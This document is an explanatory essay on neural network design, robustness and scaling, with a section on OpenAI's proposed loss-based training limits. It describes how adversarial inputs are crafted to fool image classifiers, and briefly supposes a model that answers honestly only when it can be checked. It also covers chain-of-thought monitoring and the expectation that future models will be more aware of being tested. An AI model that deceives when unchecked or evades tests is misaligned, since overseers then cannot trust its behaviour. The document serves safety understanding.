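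Developers fit a network's behaviour instead of writing it. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues contrast ordinary software, which people write as explicit instructions, with "inscrutable weights learned by gradient optimizers". They point out that no short patch can make such a system free of errors, because each parameter affects many predictions. In the bus network, someone could correct the 24-minute ride by setting the multiplier on A to 2.4, but the prediction for a ride of 2 stops and 3 kilometres would then rise from 10 minutes to 12, even if 10 was correct. Developers may not fully understand why the training works, either. DeepSeek found two ways to prevent sudden jumps in V4's loss but left open the question of how they work.

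Training also doesn't measure what the network is trying to do, if anything. Two networks that give the same outputs on all the training examples have the same loss, however different they are inside. One language model might give honest answers because it values honesty, and another because honest answers scored well whenever somebody could check them. If somebody could check every question in the training data, both models have the same loss.

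Nothing guarantees how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose every ride in the data has more kilometres than stops. Unit B then outputs zero throughout training, so its slopes are always zero, and its multiplier in the second layer stays at its random starting value. If that value is 1, the network predicts 22 minutes for a city ride of 6 stops and 4 kilometres. If it is 1,000, the network predicts 2,020 minutes. Both networks fit the training data equally well, and adding more rides of the same kind would not change that. Weight decay would shrink the multiplier, but it would do so regardless of how long city rides take. Testing has the same limit, because developers can only check particular cases.

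None of this requires gradient descent. Evolutionary search would also fit the network to a score and leave unit B just as unconstrained. These conclusions depend on the most general level, software that learns from data, so they would still hold if developers trained networks another way. At the next, more specific level, gradient descent favours networks whose output responds smoothly to their parameters, and such networks tend to respond smoothly to their inputs too.

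### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. They altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly until it labelled every one an ostrich, though people could hardly see the difference. They called these altered images adversarial examples and produced one for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

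These networks were far more vulnerable to changes tailored to them than to random noise. On pictures of handwritten digits, tailored changes brought a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large left the digits hardly readable, but the network still answered correctly about half the time.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the networks' highly nonlinear functions contained rare pockets of error that random sampling would seldom hit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks are too linear. Suppose a classifier multiplies three inputs by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive. Inputs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 give a total of 0.06, so the output is yes. Changing each input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the total gives 0.3, 0.7 and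 0.1. The total is then −0.04, so the output is no.

In general, if every input can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the output of a linear function with weights $w_i$ can change by up to

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The example has three inputs, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. With an invented average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, which is about the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the output can move by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move it by about 0.03. This explains why noise does so little and a tailored change does so much.

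The argument assumes that the weights don't shrink in proportion as the number of inputs grows, because otherwise the total would stay the same. It is exact only for linear functions, but a change of 0.007 was still enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep convolutional network from 2014. On handwritten digits, with a larger change of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates of 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network, whose wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%.

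The researchers also tested a much less linear kind of network, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. The same changes still caused an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, which would have warned anyone using it. Gradient descent can train an RBF network, so the weakness does not follow from gradient descent alone. However, shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the researchers tried deeper networks with similar properties, every version that resisted the changes fitted even its training data badly.

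This may explain why the weakness has outlasted so many designs. Developers keep the architectures that gradient descent can train easily, and these tend to be nearly linear. The researchers wrote that models that are "easy to optimize are easy to perturb", and they hoped that more powerful optimisers would one day make less linear models practical. Optimisers have improved since then, but DeepSeek says it adopted Muon for faster and more stable training, which is unrelated to making a network less linear.

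### How far they carry from one network to another

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits just enough to make one model misclassify all of them, then tested other models on the altered images. The two deeper models in this table each have two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one model and 200 in the other.

| Altered to fool | Error of linear classifier | Error of 100-unit network | Error of 200-unit network |
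|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 100-unit network | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| 200-unit network | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% |
| None (larger random noise) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is clearly real, since larger noise did almost nothing to the deeper networks. But it is far from universal and depends heavily on the size of the change. The images altered to fool the linear classifier barely affected the deeper networks. A linear classifier with much stronger weight decay took changes more than twice as large to fool, and those images fooled each of the deeper networks nearly half the time.

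Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made to fool one network could fool others trained on entirely separate images. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that this happens because networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they compared models' errors on altered digits. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and an RBF network. This supports the explanation but, as the researchers acknowledged, doesn't account for every case.

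*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that adversarial examples can transfer between architectures, between tasks such as outlining objects and detecting them, and even between neural networks and support vector machines, an older technique trained quite differently. Part of the weakness therefore seems to extend beyond neural networks.

### Attempts at a defence

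Goodfellow and colleagues found that several plausible defences did little. Combining the answers of twelve networks still left a 91.1% error rate on digits altered to fool the group. A network trained to model what digits look like, as well as to tell them apart, had a 97.5% error rate. Adding random noise to the training images left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the noise.

Adversarial training worked much better. At each step, the researchers altered the training images to fool the current network, and gave the ordinary and altered images equal weight in the loss. The error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network also became slightly better at reading ordinary digits. But when it misread an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The result covers only one size of change and one quick way of choosing it, so a more thorough search might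 have found more failures.

Seven years later, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and that the field had concentrated too much on changes too small to see. A malicious program, for example, doesn't have to resemble a harmless one to get past a detector.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still treats the transfer of attacks between models with different architectures and training data as a risk, and lists language and speech systems among those affected. The problem takes a different form in language, because text has no equivalent of shifting a pixel by 0.007. But Kimi K3 and many other current models also accept images, so the original form may apply to them. These studies support the view that the weakness comes with this way of building AI, but they all predate the frontier models of 2026, so they can't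 show how severe it is in those models.

Of the four things that can transfer, the problem transferred most clearly. Someone who read the 2014 paper and assumed only that later systems would be nearly linear networks trained by gradient descent could have expected the same weakness in them. The concept also lasted, as did the method of adversarial training, which developers can apply to any differentiable network if they are willing to pay for it. A finished solution did not transfer, because the network that Goodfellow and colleagues made more resistant can only read handwritten digits. To protect a different model, developers have to repeat the training and measure again how well it worked.

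## Network architecture: convolution, recurrence, attention and experts

The architecture of frontier systems has changed far more than the way developers train them. Each major design since 2012 removed a limit of an older one, but older designs often came back as parts of newer ones. Kimi K3, for example, uses convolution, recurrence, attention and experts.

### Convolution and the residual connection

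A convolutional layer takes in a grid of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and slides a small filter across it. For a single row of pixels $x$, a filter with weights $w_a$ and an added constant $b$ gives

$$y_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_a w_a\, x_{j+a} + b\Big)$$

If the pixels are 0, 0, 1, 1, the weights are −1 and 1, and $b = 0$, the filter outputs 0, 1, 0, and the only nonzero output is where the pixels change from dark to light.

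In an older, fully connected layer, every input has its own weight for every output. A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in an image, so it needs far fewer weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights in total. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need roughly 40 billion. The convolutional design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that the same patterns can appear anywhere in a picture, assumptions that Krizhevsky and colleagues considered mostly correct. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a version of AlexNet left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

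AlexNet had eight layers, and adding many more made such networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that the top guess of a plain 18-layer network was wrong for 27.9% of images, compared with 28.5% for a plain 34-layer network. The deeper network also did worse on the training images. This was puzzling because it could have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, yet gradient descent didn't find that solution.

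Their remedy was to add each small group of layers' input to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here $F$ is what the layers compute. They now only have to output zero to pass the input through unchanged. This residual connection adds no parameters, and with it the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained networks with 152 layers, and a combination of their networks won the 2015 competition with a top-five error of 3.57%. They thought vanishing slopes probably hadn't caused the original problem, since the slopes they measured looked healthy, and they left the true cause for later work.

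### Recurrence and the LSTM

Sentences vary in length, and a word can depend on another one far away. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

The new state depends on the current token $x_t$ and the previous state, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrices $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step, so the network can process a sentence of any length.

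Training such a network is difficult because the slope for an early token picks up another factor at every later step. If each factor is 0.9, a token 100 steps back has about 0.00003 of its original influence on the update. If each is 1.1, the influence grows almost 14,000-fold. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which dates from the 1990s, avoids much of this with a separate memory cell:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

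The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $z_t$ to add. When a forget gate is 1, the slope passes back through that step unchanged, and *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes how error can then flow across many steps without vanishing or exploding. The step also simply adds to the old memory in that case, much like a residual connection across time instead of depth.

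The LSTM was hard to improve by small changes. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, tested eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None was significantly better than the standard version, and removing the forget gate was among the most harmful changes.

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM to read an English sentence and another to write the French translation. The system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system built from tables of phrases. The best system that year scored 37.0.

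The second LSTM received only 8,000 numbers to represent the English sentence, however long it was. The distance between corresponding English and French words also remained a problem. When Sutskever and colleagues reversed the order of the English words, a single LSTM's translation score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. They believed this worked because it put the first few English words close to the first few French ones.

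### Attention

Attention lets the network look back at every token instead of relying on a summary. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query for what it is looking for, a key for what it can be matched on, and a value for what it passes on. With these lists stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores every query against every key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with $d$. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if the word "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired" has scaled scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "slept" and "because", the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, ignoring the other words. If the values for those three words are 10, 2 and 4, the output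 is about 8.5, mostly from "cat".

Earlier translation systems had combined attention with a recurrent network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and called the result the transformer. Each of its layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

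Without the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, this has the same form as the bus network. Both parts have residual connections, so a vector for each token, called the residual stream, runs through the whole network and every part adds to it.

In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can process all its tokens at once, while an LSTM still has to finish each token before starting the next. For a text of $n$ tokens with vectors of length $d$, an attention layer needs on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$. For a 50-token sentence and $d = 512$, attention therefore needs about a tenth as many operations. The larger transformer trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and beat the best earlier English-to-German translation results by more than 2 BLEU points.

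Transformers came to vision later, when Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, a 2023 work on video and driving, recounts that vision transformers trained on 1.3 million images scored a few points below convolutional networks of the same size. After pretraining on much larger collections, they matched or beat the best results. Building in convolution's assumption about nearby pixels therefore helped most when data was scarce, and networks with enough data could do without it.

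### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary network every parameter takes part in every prediction, so ten times as many parameters cost about ten times as much computation. A mixture-of-experts layer breaks that link with a router $G$, which gives most of the experts $E_i$ a weight of exactly zero:

$$y = \sum_i G(x)_i\, E_i(x)$$

The computer can skip every expert with zero weight. Suppose the router scores four experts 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the top two. Softmax gives those two weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two get zero weight, so they don't need to run. If the top two experts output 10 and 20 respectively, the layer's output is about 12.7.

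*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made it practical to build very large models that use only a few of their experts, or sub-networks, at a time. Shazeer and colleagues compared language models that each used 4 experts at a time and needed roughly equal computation per token. The largest had 4,096 experts to choose from, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24% lower than that of a model with only 4. Routers tended to keep choosing the same few experts, which then got more training and were chosen even more often, so Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use.

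"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" was published five months before the transformer paper and put its experts between LSTM layers. Later models replaced the LSTM layers with attention but kept the experts. Kimi reports that K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, for each token.

### Linear attention and the return of recurrence

Attention needed less computation than recurrence in 2017 because the sentences being processed were short, with fewer tokens ($n$) than each token's vector had dimensions ($d$). At a million tokens, with $d$ still at 512, attention's $n^2 d$ operations are about 2,000 times recurrence's $n d^2$. An attention network must also store keys and values for every earlier token while generating text.

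Linear-attention layers and state-space models such as Mamba solve this by going back to a memory of fixed size. In Kimi Delta Attention, which most of K3's layers use, the memory is a matrix $M$. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives its update for each token, which in slightly different notation is

$$M_t = M_{t-1}D_t + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}D_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The matrix $D_t$ fades parts of the old memory at different rates. The layer then looks up what the faded memory holds for the key $k_t$ and moves it a fraction $\beta_t$ of the way toward the new value $v_t$. Suppose the memory for one key holds 5, the fading factor is 0.8, the new value is 9 and $\beta_t$ is 0.5. The 5 fades to 4, and the update moves it halfway to 9, which gives 6.5.

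The factors in $D_t$ do the same job as the LSTM's forget gate, but unlike that gate, they don't depend on the previous step's output, so a computer can process long stretches of text in parallel during training. The correction is exactly one step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\beta_t$, on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_t - Mk_t \rVert^2$. Such a layer therefore learns by updating its memory as it reads, while the network's parameters stay fixed.

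Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that each unit of this kind in K3 stores one 128 by 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention unit with keys and values of length 128 would store that many after 64 tokens, and its memory would keep growing with each new token. But a fixed memory has to lose some information, as the 8,000 numbers in the 2014 translation system did. Developers therefore usually combine fixed-memory layers with ordinary attention layers, so that some layers can still look up any earlier token exactly.

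These mixtures were slow to reach the largest models. In mid-2023, the essayist Gwern wrote that many alternatives to the standard transformer had been proposed, but none had replaced it in more than a few niches. In October 2025, *Kimi Linear* reported the first such hybrid to outperform full attention in fair comparisons. But the Chinese company MiniMax went back from linear to full attention the same year, as jianyuh's *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) records.

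### What led in each field

Convolutional and recurrent networks led in different fields at the same time, although people often list the designs as "convolutional, recurrent, transformer", as if each had replaced the one before.

| Period | Vision | Language | General-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | Convolutional networks | Phrase-based systems in translation, with LSTMs catching up | None |
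| 2015–2016 | Convolutional networks with residual connections | LSTMs, often with attention | None |
| 2017–2019 | Convolutional networks with residual connections | Transformers | Early forerunners such as GPT-2, a transformer |
| 2020–2022 | Convolutional networks and vision transformers | Transformers | Transformers |
| 2023–2025 | Mostly transformers | Transformers | Transformers, increasingly with experts |
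| 2026 | Mostly transformers | Same as general-purpose systems | Open models: experts, with cheaper attention or recurrent layers. Closed models: unpublished |

Neural networks have led in vision since 2012, but the first row also shows that they took a few years longer to lead in translation.

The best public evidence on current designs comes from models whose parameters anyone can download. Machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists seven such models from November 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters, and all seven use mixture of experts. Only one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has recurrent layers. The other six use attention throughout and reduce the computation it requires. For example, Tencent's Hy4 selects 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to for each new one, and a model from the Marin project attends only to the most recent 2,048 tokens in three quarters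 of its layers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In the other 24 layers, Moonshot replaced full attention with a version that selects up to 2,048 tokens. Moonshot made this change within about three months, starting from the finished K3.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their strongest models. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for how well its models predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called this "great and rare transparency", but the figures do not describe the models' architecture. The most capable systems may resemble the open ones, or they may use an architecture that nobody outside these companies has seen.

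### What survived the changes

| | AlexNet, 2012 | Transformer, 2017 | Kimi K3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main operation | Matrix multiplication | Matrix multiplication | Matrix multiplication |
| Simple nonlinearity | Negative numbers become zero | Negative numbers become zero | A smooth function built from sigmoid and tanh |
| Residual connection | None | Each part adds its output to its input | Layers also weight the outputs of earlier blocks |
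| Normalization (rescaling to keep numbers in a steady range) | After two layers | After every part | Throughout |
| Differentiable from end to end | Yes | Yes | Except where the router selects experts |

A convolution is a matrix multiplication because it can be written as multiplication by a large matrix in which most entries are zero and the rest repeat. Matrix multiplication has probably lasted partly because of hardware. Shazeer and colleagues noted that GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and both the LSTM's decline and the design of Kimi Delta Attention fit a preference for operations that GPUs can run in parallel, so different hardware might favour different designs.

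Networks have become slightly less differentiable. A tiny change to the input can change which experts the router picks, making the output jump. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary" but had seen no problems from them in practice, and they still trained the router by backpropagation. Layers that select 2,048 tokens have similar jumps. Calculating a model's sensitivity to its input still gives the right answer between jumps, but it doesn't show where the jumps are.

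The residual connection, in use since 2015, is also changing. DeepSeek V4 carries several residual streams side by side and mixes them at each layer. In K3, a layer can instead receive a weighted sum of earlier outputs,

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

where the network computes the weights $\alpha_i$. If three blocks have produced 2, 4 and 6, an ordinary residual stream holds 12, while weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 5.2. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that this method loses the ordinary residual stream at the boundary of each block, and proposes a variant that keeps it. Every version still gives later layers a direct route to earlier results. The single running sum, which many interpretability tools read, is less secure.

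### Whether "transformer" is a stable level

Whether frontier systems are still transformers depends on how much of the 2017 design the word includes. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms used in 101 language models, catalogued up to about September 2026. Only 3 mainly use the original form of attention, and one of those is GPT-2 from 2019. But 100 have some form of attention between tokens, and 22 have recurrent layers, nearly always alongside attention. The catalogue includes many small models and several versions of the same ones, so these counts don't show how common each mechanism is among frontier models.

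Both readings of those numbers have supporters. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes that the models of 2024 and 2025 closely resemble GPT-2 in structure, though nearly every component has changed. Shin (2026), in *LLM internals*, finds that open models share the same overall structure but increasingly differ in their internal details.

The ambiguity matters for bets on AI architecture. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like" model will lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on that wager, has stood at 64%, while a similar Metaculus question (2024) has stood at 98%. The figures come from different people and possibly different dates, but bettors could also disagree about whether a model like K3 counts as "Transformer-like". Manifold's *Will the most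 capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* is meant to avoid this problem with a definition that starts from multi-head self-attention and lists permitted modifications.

For safety research, it is useful to name the architectural feature each result depends on. A method that reads attention weights covers every layer that moves information between tokens in a 2017 transformer. It covers only 24 of 93 such layers in Kimi K3 and 12 of 60 in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, where most of them are Mamba layers. A method that needs only a vector for each token at each layer applies to all three models, though what those vectors contain may differ.

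Some safety arguments depend on features that vary from one transformer to another. Google DeepMind's plan set aside goal drift partly because current architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning. Developers can now restore some of that capacity by running the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token passes through 106 layers, about a third more than if each layer ran once. That is a small increase, but repeating the layers ten times would add much more, and the model would still be a transformer by almost anyone's definition.

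## Scaling laws and pretraining loss as measures that cross designs

An LSTM and Kimi K3 have very different layouts, but both can predict the next token of a text, so anyone with access to them can compare their average errors on the same unseen text. For a network that has just finished pretraining, this average error is the pretraining loss. It remains meaningful when developers replace the architecture, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing a safety rule on it.

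### Two ways a new design can lower the loss

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers spend more computation, or compute, on training. A scaling law describes the pattern:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however long training lasts because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "my favourite colour is". The other term is the reducible loss. $A$ sets its size, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

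In practice $\gamma$ is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured value of 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 6%, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

Researchers compare designs by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from vision, where by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, a gain of 44.

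A new design can lower $A$ or raise $\gamma$. If the old design uses compute $C$, and the new one matches it with $C/f$, then setting the two reducible losses equal gives

$$f = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\gamma} \quad\text{if only } A \text{ changes}, \qquad f = C^{\,1-\gamma_{\text{old}}/\gamma_{\text{new}}} \quad\text{if only } \gamma \text{ changes}$$

The first saving is the same at every scale, while the second grows with compute. Suppose the old design has an exponent of 0.08. One rival lowers $A$ by about 17%, and another raises the exponent to 0.1. Counting compute in multiples of the amount at which the second rival merely ties with the old design, these invented numbers give:

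| Compute used by the old design | Saving from lower $A$ | Saving from higher $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 100,000 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10 billion | 10 times | 100 times |

A laboratory that tested both rivals only at the smallest scale would choose the wrong one for large models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, and that people might never discover them without a lot of compute.

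Whether new designs change $A$ or $\gamma$ affects how far ahead safety researchers can forecast. If they only change $A$, switching to a new architecture is like multiplying compute by a fixed factor, and forecasts made on the old architecture would need a single correction. If they change $\gamma$, the old forecasts become less accurate as compute grows, and tests on small versions of a new design may give little warning of how good the large versions will be.

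### Where the gains since 2012 came from

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data contributes more to performance every year. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this is a roughly 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency.

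Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that number. They started with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements, which is called ablation. For instance, they replaced the activation function (the simple nonlinear step between matrix multiplications), the way the network represents word order, the normalization and the optimiser. Most of these improvements contributed less than a factor of two, and common ways of varying the learning rate during training made almost no difference.

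Together, all the tested improvements, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlap. Including estimates from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) raised the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

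The researchers then looked for savings that grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers, which left out four improvements made since 2017. The retro and modern transformers had nearly identical scaling exponents, so the four improvements together gave a saving that stayed roughly constant as scale grew. In a separate comparison, using Adam instead of plain gradient descent also gave a roughly constant saving.

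The LSTM's exponent was clearly worse. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9, the reducible losses at these targets are 3.4 and 2.5. An exponent of 0.093 implies that the transformer needed about 27 times as much compute to reach the second target as the first, so the LSTM needed about 100 times as much. Extending the two curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 puts the transformer ahead by a factor of about 77.

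Gundlach and colleagues found one other saving that grows with scale, which comes from how developers divide compute between network size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional compute into larger networks. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. The two rules agree reasonably well for the small models on which Kaplan's group based its advice, but diverge for larger ones.

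Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the pieces look like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Constant savings | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a 10-fold gain. The two growing savings account for 88% of the total.

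The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, because it assumes $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations and the researchers fitted their curves to training runs of $10^{16}$ operations and up. Their networks had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so even the largest was less than half the size of AlexNet. They found that the two growing savings still make up most of the total if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than they measured. But the sizes of the gains are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and more careful tuning might improve that exponent. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

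Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Better data or many small unlisted inventions might explain the gap. Their estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that models with more compute also tended to have better methods, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate by a factor of ten.

### Whether the exponent depends on the architecture

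Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain in 2017 was about 60-fold, close to Gundlach and colleagues' 77-fold. The two groups disagree about whether the gain grew afterwards. A constant saving would still have been about 60-fold in 2023, while a better scaling exponent would have raised it to several hundred-fold.

The historical record isn't enough to determine whether scaling exponents depend on architecture. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their model and preferred one with fixed exponents, but versions in which the exponents differ between architectures or change over time fitted the data about as well. The historical models also differed in their data, size and tuning at the same time, so a controlled experiment like the one with LSTMs is better suited to the question, even at a much smaller scale.

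The evidence from other work is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite several experiments that found little change in the exponent across architectures or optimisers, and theoretical work that attributes the exponent mainly to the data. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech. The LSTM may be an exception among designs that otherwise scale alike, but it is an important one because it was the leading design for language until 2017.

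The evidence suggests that "transformer" is a useful category for forecasting loss, even though developers have replaced most of the original parts. A scaling law measured on transformers in 2018 could have forecast the loss of 2023 transformers with a modest correction, while forecasts based on LSTMs would have been far too pessimistic. It is unclear which case a hybrid like Kimi K3 resembles, because the experiments cover only inventions made before 2024 and did not include K3's kind of recurrent layer.

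When a method's compute saving grows with scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against a transformer without experts. A forecaster who assumes that methods will keep improving by 63% a year may be expecting gains that nobody building transformers would see.

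### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the general approach matters more than the details. He grants that developers use many techniques, but thinks these are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

He calls the predictor a compressor because the two are equivalent. A good compression scheme gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, recording that token takes one bit, while a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store it.

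Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. Log-perplexity is another name for the average loss per token. Assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice, it converts into the probability that the model typically gives to the right token:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
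|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Models that Pachocki expects to bring further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The differences in loss look small for such large differences in ability, partly because every figure includes an irreducible loss of unknown size. If that irreducible loss were 0.6 for this code, the reducible loss would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.16 between the first row and the third, a drop of almost 60%.

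Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (David Manheim, 2026) quotes a passage from the proposal in which Pachocki also expects models in the lowest range to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He says he doesn't know what new capabilities they will have, and that people may not be testing for them yet.

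That uncertainty is a good reason to want a general measure. A test for one skill, such as designing viruses, won't detect a different skill that nobody thought to test for. A limit on training compute would also be general, but it would loosen as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a developer under a fixed limit could match what would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. A limit on loss would not loosen in this way, because a better architecture or optimiser brings a developer closer to the limit just as extra compute does.

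### The fall in loss during 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

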